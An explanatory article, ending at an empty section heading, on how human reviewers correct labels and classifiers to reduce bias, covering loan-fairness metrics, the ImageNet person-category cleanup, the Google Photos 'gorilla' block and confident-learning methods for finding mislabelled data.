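# Human correction of labels and classifiers to remove bias in machine learning

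## What does it mean to correct a label or a classifier, and where does bias enter?

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine learning to decide who gets a loan, extra care or an interview. The software learns from examples that people have already sorted, so it can repeat any prejudice or error in those examples. Human correction is one remedy. A reviewer, a customer or a member of the public marks a label or a decision as offensive, wrong or unfair, and the developers use that judgement to clean the data, retrain the model or switch off part of it.

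There are also automatic remedies for bias, but each requires someone to choose a formula for fairness first. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 20 such formulas, many of which conflict, and gives this as a reason to ask the people the decisions affect.

### A loan classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of categories. The same researchers built one that can serve as an example throughout, with the categories accept and reject. They used Home Credit, a public collection of loan records. Each record has features, such as income, years in the current job and car ownership, and a label, the category attached to the record. Here the label is whether the client had trouble paying. To build the classifier, the researchers ran a program that looked for patterns linking 49 features to the label in 70,000 records,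 the training set. The classifier was right on 66.59% of the 30,000 records they had held back.

Their classifier adds up the results of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than a certain amount. The training program tries possible questions, keeps the one that splits the records into two groups with the least mixed labels, and repeats the process on each group. It treats every label as correct, so if the records list reliable payers as defaulters, it picks the questions that best reproduce the mistake.

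Retraining means fitting the model again after someone has changed the data or the training objective. Correcting a label in a file doesn't affect a bank's decisions about applicants until the bank retrains its model. If an engineer adjusts the classifier but doesn't correct the file, the next round of training on that file may bring the old error back.

### Putting a number on unequal treatment

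A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or age, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Suppose we compare two groups that differ in such a trait, using 200 invented applicants whose later behaviour the bank knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Approved, out of 50 who would repay | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) |
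| Approved, out of 50 who would default | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |

*Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the widely used software toolkit Fairlearn, defines the demographic parity ratio as the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's. Here the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and equal rates would give 1.

The equal opportunity difference compares loan approval rates between groups, counting only people who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the underlying idea that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In the table, the difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and the ideal is 0.

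The average odds difference also includes defaulters. It averages the gap among those who would repay (0.40) and the gap among those who would default (0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20), which gives 0.30. The toolkit AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's, so it would print −0.30, but Taka and colleagues report such gaps as positive numbers. For gender, their loan classifier started with a ratio of 0.76, an equal opportunity difference of 0.14 and an average odds difference of 0.15. The corresponding values for age were much worse, at 0.46, 0.39 and 0.43.

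These measures can give very different results. Suppose the bank fixes its ratio by approving 30 more people from group B, all of whom will default. Both groups now have a 60% approval rate, so the ratio is 1. Group B's approval rate among defaulters rises to 70%, which is 0.40 above group A's, while its rate among reliable payers is still 0.40 below. The two gaps cancel under AIF360's formula, so the average odds difference is 0. Only the equal opportunity difference, still 0.40, shows that half of group B's good customers go without a loan. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for much the same reason: a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

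A ratio of 0.8 often serves as a pass mark. According to Fairlearn's guide, this "four-fifths rule" comes from US federal employment regulation, where a lower ratio is only initial evidence of discrimination, and it has no standing elsewhere. A lender, for example, could not rely on it. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) are less careful in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, where they write that a lower ratio means discrimination under US law. US enforcement has also shrunk. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate impact (rules that look neutral but fall harder on one group). Fair-lending rules have been narrowed too, and Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the change is now before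 a federal court.

### Where the bias comes from

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts sources of bias by the stage where they enter, because the right remedy depends on the stage. Four sources matter most for human correction.

Bias may come from the list of categories. A bank that labels its customers "reliable" or "feckless" is recording judgements of their character, and applying the labels more carefully will not fix that. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had slurs among its categories for people.

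Labels can also be wrong when the categories are sound. Typing errors and honest confusion produce label noise, which can affect anyone, whereas label bias means that the wrong labels fall systematically on one group. Label bias often arises when what matters is hard to observe and a substitute is recorded in its place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of using health spending to represent medical need, which understates the need of people who have poor access to care. Ordinary testing does not catch this bias because it checks whether the model predicts the substitute.

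Wrong labels can also distort fairness measures. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list as defaulters the 25 reliable payers in group B whom the classifier rejects. Measured against those records, the classifier approves every member of group B listed as reliable, compared with 90% in group A. The equal opportunity difference then suggests a small advantage for group B, the group that the bank is wronging.

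Unbalanced examples are the source of bias that gets the most public attention. If few loans in the training set went to young people, the classifier has little data on how young people repay.

The last source of bias is the features. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The weekday on which someone applied might be one. A proxy, such as a first name, indirectly carries information about a protected attribute. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the subtler example of "days worked in the past three years", a measure of job stability that counts against women who took maternity leave. Because of proxies, a bank gains little by deleting the gender column. Hardt and colleagues call that approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because the other columns usually encode the same information.

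Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much each source of bias matters. They altered the training data by known amounts in five tabular and two medical imaging datasets, then tested the resulting classifiers on unaltered data. On a standard income dataset, removing all women from the training set raised the equal opportunity difference between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. Switching only a fifth of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable had the same effect, and switching all of them raised the difference to 0.55. On chest images, the difference rose from 0.01 to 0.06 with no women in the training set, and to 0.48 with all their favourable labels switched. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group had almost no effect.

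Proxies explain much of the variation. To measure their strength, the researchers trained a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from the remaining features, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The income data scored 0.93 for gender. Two datasets, on reoffending and on employment, scored below 0.7, and in these even switching all the labels did not significantly widen the gap. A classifier can only learn to treat a group worse if its features reveal who belongs to the group; otherwise the false labels lower everyone's results.

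Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. This result is shakier, because although the gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, the difference exceeded its own standard deviation in only one of the six. Their "unbiased" test data are also random samples of the original datasets, with whatever bias those already had. Still, the finding that wrong labels do more damage than people missing from the data is a good reason to spend reviewers' time on labels.

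The source of a bias can be difficult to identify. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model can favour one sex even when every label is accurate, if the data omit a feature that matters for the outcome and is more common in one sex. The model then uses recorded features that differ between men and women as proxies for the missing one. The result often looks just like label bias, but relabelling would not help because the missing feature has to be added to the data.

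### Where a person can step in

The loan classifier offers six places for a correction, and each has its own reach.

- Deleting a category such as "feckless" from the list stops later models from assigning it, but leaves the remaining categories and their labels as they were.
- Relabelling a past loan from "defaulted" to "repaid" changes what the next model learns from that loan, and leaves alone both the model in use and every label that nobody reviewed.
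- Marking a decision as unfair, in the system of Taka and colleagues, adds that application to the training set with the opposite outcome; this pulls the retrained model towards a different answer in similar cases but does not tell it what was unfair.
- Correcting the reasons, for example by lowering the weight on gender as the users of Nakao and colleagues could, changes how far the model relies on a feature and leaves the labels, and any proxies for that feature, in place.
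- Switching off a feature inside the model applies mostly to neural networks, which build up internal features of their own; it takes one signal out of the decision but leaves the training data and any duplicates of the signal, so the bias may be hidden and not gone.
- Adjusting the finished output changes who gets a loan and leaves the model exactly as good or bad at telling payers from defaulters as it was before.

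The last of these is the easiest, since it needs no retraining, and Hardt and colleagues showed how to do it with the least loss of accuracy. Their method uses only the model's output and the applicant's group. The invented table shows the harm that restriction can cause. Suppose the bank wants group B's reliable payers to have the same 90% chance of approval as group A's. With only the yes-or-no decisions, it can approve 80% of group B's 70 rejected applicants at random. That adds 20 reliable payers, which closes the gap, but it also adds 36 people who will default and raises group B's approval rate among defaulters to 82%. The bank could instead turn away good customers in group A until the rates match. Either way, someone is harmed because the classifier predicts poorly for group B. Hardt and colleagues see a merit in this, because the lender bears more of the cost and has a motive to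 collect better data.

### Predict, show, correct, retrain

Many corrections happen in bulk, when a team cleans a dataset over several months and then trains a new model. Interactive machine learning instead works in short rounds. The model makes predictions, a person reviews them and corrects some, the model retrains, and the person sees the new predictions.

The approach goes back to Crayons, a program that Fails and Olsen presented in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* in 2003. They wanted designers with no knowledge of machine learning to be able to build tools such as a hand tracker. The designer paints a few strokes of "skin" and a few of "background" over a photograph. The program trains a decision tree on the painted pixels, then classifies the whole image and shows the result as a transparent colour on top of it. In their example, the first classifier labelled too much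 of the hand as background. The designer painted more skin, but the retrained classifier then labelled some of the background as skin. One more round of painting fixed most of that error. A companion paper, *Interactive machine learning* (2003), described the general method.

Fails and Olsen insisted that retraining take only one to three seconds. They cared less about how well the classifier handled new pictures, since the designer could always paint another correction. However, Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, revisits the timings from their own test of ten users, who finished a skin classifier in three to four minutes with an algorithm that generalised better but needed more than ten with one that trained faster. Waiting a little longer for each update saved time overall. Sporring also distinguishes between correcting the result on the screen and improving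 a model that will meet other cases later. For example, overturning a rejected loan helps that applicant, but whether it helps the next one depends on the retraining.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) gave the field its usual description: updates are rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and small enough for the user to see what each correction did. The paper also collected evidence that people do not simply answer questions without tiring, as many algorithms assume. People who taught a robot grew annoyed at its constant questions. People who trained software agents gave more praise than criticism, and some agents then learned to avoid the goal. Users who could respond freely to an email classifier's mistakes offered many kinds of advice beyond the right label. The software also influenced its users, and some music students who trained a gesture-controlled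 instrument lowered their aims to what it could do.

Bias is harder to correct in this way than a badly outlined hand. Anyone can spot a knuckle in the wrong colour, but no one can tell from a single rejected application that the bank approves 60% of one group and 30% of another. The loan systems of Nakao and colleagues and of Taka and colleagues therefore show not only the decision but also the weight on each feature and the approval rates for different groups of applicants.

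## What happens when people delete or block offensive labels?

The bluntest correction is to remove a label entirely. Dataset maintainers can delete a category before anyone trains on it, or a company can stop a running product from displaying the word. The best-known deletion was in ImageNet, a photograph collection whose categories included slurs. The best-known block is in Google Photos, where a search for gorillas still returned nothing eight years after the company blocked the word.

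### How slurs became categories

ImageNet's makers wanted pictures for as many English nouns as possible. In 2009 they took their categories from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been compiling since 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into entries and arranges them in a tree. For example, "husky" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", and one branch of the tree is "person".

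*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet's creators collected its images. They ran each entry through image search engines, which were right only about a tenth of the time, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a word, its definition and a set of photographs, and clicked on every photograph that matched. About 50,000 workers checked 160 million candidates. The finished collection had about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people.

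The ImageNet team dropped every entry that WordNet's own definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but many insults aren't marked this way. Nobody asked the workers whether the remaining words were acceptable things to call someone. *Excavating AI*, by Crawford and Paglen, gives examples of the insults that remained, including a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labelled "snob".

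### ImageNet Roulette

ImageNet's person categories had been public for ten years and had drawn little attention when Kate Crawford, a researcher, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, trained a classifier only on them. They put it on a website called ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photograph. A face detector found the faces, the classifier assigned each one a category, and the site returned the photograph with the labels attached. According to Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, the classifier used 2,395 categories.

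The site went viral in September 2019. Ruiz (2019) reports in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* that white users tended to get silly occupations, such as "pipe smoker" for an editor at a technology magazine, while people of colour reported getting racist slurs. One user wrote that the site returned only words for Black people, some of them insulting, whatever the picture.

People who post their results are not a random sample, so nobody knows how often this happened. Crawford and Paglen had also designed the site to draw on the offensive categories because they wanted the public to see them. Roulette usefully showed that a classifier reproduces the categories its makers give it, but it had little bearing on products in use at the time because few developers trained anything on the person categories alone.

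The clean-up of ImageNet began before Roulette, although the headline of Ruiz's article credits Roulette with it. Yang and colleagues, a team from Princeton and Stanford that included some of ImageNet's creators, began their review on 1 September 2018 and suspended downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Roulette may have hurried the team's announcement on 17 September 2019, five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition of training images in Milan. Crawford and Paglen took the Roulette site down ten days after the announcement. According to Paglen's *ImageNet Roulette*, the work survives as an installation in museums and galleries.

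### Two tests for 2,832 words

Yang and colleagues gave the person categories to 12 graduate students in their department, who came from four countries. The students marked each word as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive words, such as slurs and profanity, are insulting in any context. Sensitive words can hurt if someone applies them to the wrong person. The instructions classed all words for race, nationality, religion, politics and sexual orientation as sensitive, along with unflattering ones such as "underling". The researchers wanted no mistakes in the safe list, so they marked every word in the spreadsheet as offensive at the start and told the students to reject a word whenever they were in doubt.

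The students rejected 1,593 words. Ruiz reports that 438 were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive, so nearly three quarters of the rejected words, including "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", were not insults. The rejected categories held 600,040 images, so each decision to reject a word removed 377 images on average, far more than any method that checks labels one at a time.

The second test was whether a photograph can show what a word means, which it can't for a word like "philanthropist". Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how easily each of the 1,239 remaining words calls up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). To catch careless workers, the researchers included 20 words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and threw out all ratings from anyone who did badly on them. They collected ratings for each word until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation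 of the earlier average, which took about nine ratings for a typical word.

The pass mark was 4. "Hobbyist" (1.20) and "bookworm" (3.77) failed, while "cashier" (4.20) and "rock star" (4.86) passed.

| | Person categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without the unsafe words | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without the words that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The rating has a known flaw. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although a photograph can show at most that someone is female. Yang and colleagues suspect that raters with daughters pictured their own. They borrowed the scale from psychology, where researchers use it to study words, because it came with a tested procedure. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) object that how easily people can imagine a word is the wrong thing to measure here, and they are clearly right about family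 words.

### The Bahamian problem

Yang and colleagues use the category "Bahamian" to explain why one might delete a harmless label. Search engines put the most distinctive pictures first, and for this word they returned people in traditional costume. The workers then agreed only on the pictures with the clearest evidence, which again meant the costume. But Bahamians wear it only on special occasions, so a classifier trained on these pictures would learn to recognise the costume and miss almost all Bahamians on an ordinary day.

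Every label in such a category may be correct. If the people in the costumes really are Bahamian, a reviewer who goes through the photographs one by one will find nothing to relabel. The distortion comes from which pictures got in, and the researchers saw no good way to fix that for a word that a picture cannot show. ("Bahamian" would have failed the first test anyway, as a nationality, but "philanthropist" has the same trouble.)

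A classifier can learn a category even if people find it hard to picture. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 photographs each, and tested it on 200 more from each. Random guessing would be right 0.7% of the time. The network was right on 63.8% of the photographs in categories that people found easy to picture, and on 53.0% in the others. It scored 89%, one of its best results, on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, although the pictures in that category were largely of ancient artefacts and some had no people in them. A high score on the test photographs is therefore no evidence that a category makes sense, since they come from the same skewed search results as the training photographs.

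### What the safe list left in

Yang and colleagues cautioned that "safe" in their first test means only that a word is not offensive. It "does not mean that it is possible, useful, or ethical" to infer the label from a picture. They added that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, so any list of safe words will go out of date.

The 12 students had judged the words without looking at the photographs, and they missed problems as a result. Luccioni and Crawford examined the cleaned dataset and found that "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" contained candid shots of people asleep on trains and in bed. "Friend" and "stranger" also remained, though a photograph can't show whose friend a person is.

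Many photographs also stayed in ImageNet after their category was deleted, because they were listed under more than one word. Luccioni and Crawford counted 25,593 of them. A picture of a "songstress" that remains under "singer" does no harm, but pictures from "cover girl" now appear under "G-string", and pictures from "lover" under "bosom". To remove a photograph completely, a team has to search for the image itself as well as the word.

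### The tools that never came

The deletion was supposed to come with two tools, one of which was a button on the website for reporting further offensive categories. According to *ImageNet Gets a Makeover*, a news item from the time, the researchers were also working out how to respond to the reports.

The other tool would have rebalanced the photographs within a category by sex, skin colour or age. To see how skewed the categories were, Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent sex, skin colour and age of people in 100 photographs from each of 139 categories. The average share with dark skin was 6.2%, but the share was 66.4% in "rapper" and 34.5% in "basketball player".

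The tool would delete photographs of the larger group until the groups matched. If the "programmer" category had 80 photographs of men and 20 of women, the tool would first delete two of the photographs of women, so that nobody could infer from a missing photograph how a worker had classified the person in it. It would then keep only 18 of the photographs of men, leaving 36 of the original 100. Balancing for sex and skin colour at once would leave too few photographs to be useful, so the researchers offered only one trait at a time.

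The team decided against publishing the workers' notes and letting others do the balancing, because a wrong guess about someone's sex or skin colour can distress the person in the picture. As a result, nobody outside the team could use the notes to check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on dark-skinned people.

Neither tool seems to have appeared. When ImageNet (2021) announced in March that the categories were gone, it mentioned neither tool and described a simpler website, mainly for downloading the data. Luccioni and Crawford's history of the dataset lists no rebalanced version. (The announcement gives the number of deleted categories as 2,702, but the released files have 2,674 fewer, which matches the table above.) The one-off judgement of 12 students therefore took effect without the part that would have let other people keep correcting it.

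### Who uses the cleaned version?

Luccioni and Crawford checked which versions of ImageNet developers train on by looking at 65 models in a popular library of ready-made image classifiers, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. One was trained on the cleaned version, and 62 were trained on versions that still contained the deleted categories, either the original 2011 release or copies that Google and Microsoft had made for themselves. Most of the models were older than the cleaned release, but 19 of the 20 newer ones were not trained on it either. Paglen had predicted something like this in Barber's article, where he pointed out that the old data was probably still on servers and home computers.

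It is hard to say how much harm this does. Developers usually take such a model as a starting point and replace its list of categories with their own, so the model never outputs the slurs. Training on the slurs might still have affected the model's internal features. Luccioni and Crawford did not test for that, which would require the methods for finding hidden bias.

Most people who say "ImageNet" mean a subset of 1,000 categories that the team picked for a yearly competition. Researchers have trained far more models on this subset than on the full collection. Only three of its categories are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. All three passed both tests, so the clean-up changed nothing in the subset.

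The smaller set still contains people. Luccioni and Crawford cite a count of 562,626 faces, spread over 17% of its images. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist who has studied bias in ImageNet, told Barber that these incidental people matter more than the person labels. A classifier can come to associate Black people with the label "basketball", or computers with young white men, and the widely used models are the ones that learn such associations. Deleting labels does not fix this, because "basketball" is not an offensive label. The ImageNet team did release a version of the set with blurred faces, which slightly reduced accuracy, but they did so to protect privacy.

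### Should software classify people from photographs at all?

Crawford and Paglen think that deleting labels, however many, is not enough. "Debtor" makes sense as an image category only if debtors share something visible in a picture. They don't, so a classifier can learn only what the people who chose the pictures thought a debtor looks like. Nineteenth-century physiognomists made the same assumption when they tried to judge criminal character from the shape of a face. On this view, the slurs are merely the most embarrassing result of a mistaken idea, and even after they are removed, a few researchers still decide what a picture of a stranger means. Even so, Crawford and Paglen told Ruiz they applauded the team "for taking the first step".

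Yang and colleagues concede much of this with the second of the two tests, which was designed to remove words that a picture cannot show. But they don't accept the full conclusion. They write that labelling people might be justified in some cases, such as identifying swimmers for safety monitoring, and that the ethics need weighing for each use. They also wonder whether "basketball player" should be replaced by "person interacting with a basketball", which describes the scene and makes no claim about who the person is.

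That distinction seems right. A lifeguard's camera only needs to detect that somebody is in the water. Luccioni and Crawford renew the objection under the name "automated essentialism", but their examples are labels that assign an identity: a person hanging up laundry is labeled a "washerwoman", and a woman holding a child is labeled a "mother". Their argument is convincing for words that describe who someone is, but much less so for words that describe what someone is visibly doing. They see more promise in datasets such as Casual Conversations, whose makers paid people to appear and let them state their own age and gender.

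*Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) is a harsher reply. Lyons had helped to create JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen had used to illustrate the belief that people's faces reveal their feelings. He answers that the expressions were posed, that his team had always described them as posed, and that it had made the pictures to study perception, not to train software. He also accuses the pair of a double standard, because they criticised datasets for using people's faces without consent and then exhibited the JAFFE women without asking them. The complaint about consent is serious, and he spent days getting a single picture withdrawn from sale. But it does not affect the argument about "debtor". His own account also partly supports the critics, since other researchers did later train classifiers on JAFFE.

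### Withdrawing a whole dataset

In June 2020, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman took their dataset 80 Million Tiny Images offline instead of cleaning it, and asked everyone to delete their copies. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had reported racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels that year. The creators had built the dataset in 2006 by collecting the images that search engines returned for 53,464 WordNet nouns, and no one had checked the great majority of the results.

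Tiny Images' creators could have deleted the worst words, as ImageNet's team had done, but the offensive pictures would have stayed in the dataset. The pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and people often cannot make out what they show. The creators concluded that even checking every picture by hand would not guarantee the removal of all the offensive ones. The number of pictures was less of an obstacle than their low resolution. At 50 a minute, the average speed that Crawford and Paglen report for ImageNet's workers, one person would need about 13 working years to check all 80 million pictures, and ImageNet's team had organised twice as many checks.

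In 2019, soon after several face datasets vanished from the web, Crawford and Paglen argued that people keep using copies of withdrawn data while researchers lose the means to trace a bias back to its source. The tiny images were also withdrawn, but a hand-labelled selection of 60,000 of them, called CIFAR-10, is still a standard exercise for students of machine learning, though its ten categories are harmless things such as frogs and trucks.

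### Blocking a word in a running product

A company whose app shows users an offensive label needs a fix sooner than it can build a new dataset. In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that the new Google Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label for any picture. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reports that, according to two former employees, the error occurred because the training data had too few photographs of Black people and too few employees had tried the feature before launch.

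A photo classifier typically gives each possible label a score, and the app displays the labels that score above some threshold. Blocking a label stops the app from displaying it but does not change the scores. Suppose a photograph of a Black man gets 0.7 for "gorilla" and 0.4 for "person", and the threshold is 0.5. Before the block, the app labels him "gorilla". Afterward, it displays no label, which is a great improvement, but he still does not turn up when someone searches for people, and the next photograph of him will get much the same scores. Only retraining the classifier on better data could change the scores.

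In January 2018, Tom Simonite tested Google Photos for *Wired* with 40,000 pictures, including many of animals. The app was good at finding most species, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked these words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. When *The New York Times* tested the app with 44 pictures five years later, those searches failed too, so the block seems to have spread. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

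Apple's app behaved almost identically. It found other animals, but it returned a picture for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in it, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so the evidence for a deliberate block is circumstantial. Both apps could find lemurs, which look less like people. Amazon's app returned all sorts of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all.

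The New York Times also tried Google Lens, which searches the web for pictures similar to a photograph. Lens did not name the gorilla in the photograph, but it found pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that Google's software could recognize them.

Google's classifiers may still confuse Black people with animals. A former employee told The New York Times that, years after the first incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests. Google fixed the fault before the feature reached customers. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, an image-labelling service for other companies, with cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin was enough to make the service label it as an animal. Nothing else in the picture had changed, so skin colour must have caused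 the difference. The test used cartoons rather than photographs, and Google Vision rather than Google Photos, but it shows that blocking one word is a narrow remedy, because the same confusion can appear under a label that isn't blocked, such as "mammal".

Kayser-Bril also describes a milder kind of block. In 2020, Google Vision labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun" and the same hand, lightened, as a "tool". Google responded by showing "gun" only when the software's confidence score is very high. This will prevent many false alarms, but if dark skin still raises the score, most of the remaining ones will involve dark-skinned people.

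### Is one mistake too many?

Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported the block. She told The New York Times that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion fault will surface, and that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications". The block also inconveniences few people, because few need to search their photos for gorillas.

No ordinary test can prove that a blocked label such as "gorilla" is safe to bring back. Suppose an app labels 10 billion photographs of people and mistakes one in 100 million for a gorilla. Even this excellent classifier would produce about 100 insulting labels. To expect fewer than one, the company would need an error rate below one in 10 billion. To show with 95% confidence that it had achieved that rate, it would have to test about 30 billion photographs of people without a single mistake.

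By the same reasoning, though, the block would never have to end, and Mitchell had supported it only "at least for a while". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, asked The New York Times how anyone could trust the software for other purposes if this problem remained. He suspected that Google and Apple could by now tell people from apes but feared for their reputations. He may well be right, but users can't check while the block is in place. Google says it has diversified its training images, and it could support that claim by publishing the classifier's error rates for different skin colours with the block switched off. The block was plainly justified as an emergency measure, but eight years later it mostly kept outsiders from finding out whether Google had solved the problem.

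Mangalam (2026), in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*, reports that Google Photos users who opted into Ask Photos can now switch between results from Gemini, Google's general AI model, and the regular search. There seems to be no published test of whether either search finds gorillas.

### Letting users delete the tag

The photo-sharing site Flickr had the same problem a few weeks before Google. Its new automatic tagging system labeled a Black man an "ape" and the gate of the Dachau concentration camp a "jungle gym". *Flickr's auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* (Griffin, 2015) notes that the system also tagged a white woman as an "ape". Two photographs are too few to show whether the system made this error more often with Black people, but the label was obviously more hurtful to them.

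Flickr blocked several tags by removing them from its software's vocabulary, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*. It also told users, "If you delete an incorrect tag, our algorithm learns from that mistake". This promise was more ambitious than Google's, because a deleted tag is a new training example and can in principle change the classifier's scores, which blocking a word does not do.

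In practice, users can delete an offensive tag only after someone notices it, and by then the insult has already appeared. The deletion marks "ape" as wrong but doesn't supply the correct label. Offensive mistakes are also rare compared with harmless ones, such as a motorbike tagged as a bicycle, so most deletions will train the classifier to correct harmless mistakes. Flickr's statement gave no figures on how much the deletions helped.

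## How does a system find doubtful labels and ask a person to correct them?

Flickr's users could correct only the tags they happened to notice. To find the other mistakes, somebody has to go through all the labels, and there are usually too many. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports on one of the few complete checks, in which seven student volunteers took about two years to go through 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for CVs to 31% for letters. An earlier check of 16,000 documents had found 9.8%, so a sample is enough to estimate how many labels are wrong, though it doesn't identify the wrong labels outside the sample.

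Most teams can't spend two years reviewing every label, so they let software choose which ones people check. The choice matters because nobody corrects an error that the software misses.

### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the same collection, because a model tends to reproduce the labels it was trained on. The program splits the data into four parts, trains on three, predicts the labels of the fourth, and repeats this until it has predictions for every part.

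The program then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability that the model assigns to that category across the examples labeled with it. It flags an example as a suspected error if the example's probability for a different category reaches that category's threshold. If several categories reach their thresholds, the program picks the most probable one.

Ten invented loan records show how this works.

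| Record | Label | Probability of "repaid" | Probability of "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | repaid | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | repaid | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| D | repaid | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| E | repaid | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| F | defaulted | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| G | defaulted | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| H | defaulted | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| I | defaulted | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| J | defaulted | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The threshold for "repaid" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.78. The threshold for "defaulted" is the average of 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, which is 0.48. Record E has the label "repaid", but its probability of "defaulted" is 0.70, which is above 0.48, so it is a suspect. Record J is also a suspect, because it has the label "defaulted" but its probability of "repaid" reaches the 0.78 threshold. Record I reaches neither threshold, so the program leaves it out of the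 count.

| | Probably repaid | Probably defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "repaid" | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled "defaulted" | 1 | 3 |

To estimate the total number of errors, the program scales each row up to the number of labels it stands for. One in four of the counted "defaulted" labels looks wrong, which scales to 1.25 out of five. Adding record E gives an estimate of 2.25 wrong labels in ten.

The separate thresholds allow for the model's generally lower confidence about defaulters. A cruder rule would flag every record whose label isn't the category the model gives the highest probability, including record I.

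Northcutt and his co-authors delete the records with suspect labels and retrain the model. They can delete every record in the two error cells of the table. Or they can delete as many records as the estimated number of errors, starting either with those where the model gives the recorded label the lowest probability, or with those where another category's probability exceeds the recorded label's by the most. The most cautious method deletes a record only if both rankings select it.

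The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures, and switched some labels so that they knew which were wrong. With 40% of the training labels switched, a classifier trained in the ordinary way was right about 60% of the time. Deleting the flagged examples before training raised this to 87%. With 20% switched, the method found almost nine in ten of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct.

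Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. When people checked 500 of the labels that the method had flagged in ImageNet, they found some kind of problem with 58%, including overlapping categories, such as "missile" and "projectile", and photographs showing several objects. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar rate for newer models. On a benchmark of difficult images, 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' apparent mistakes were on images that checks had flagged as mislabelled.

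With odds like these, automatic deletion discards many correct labels, often the unusual ones. One Amazon customer gave an album one star with the comment "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." A human reviewer would have kept that label, but the method suggested the top rating because its simple model of word use could not detect the sarcasm.

A team that prefers reviewing suspect labels to deleting them must decide how many to check. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), software compares its own reading of each handwritten line with the recorded text and flags the line if the character error rate is above 25%. Almost all the labels below that rate were right. Reviewers correct or remove the bad lines but keep those that are merely difficult to read, because training requires hard examples too.

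### Errors that the model has learned

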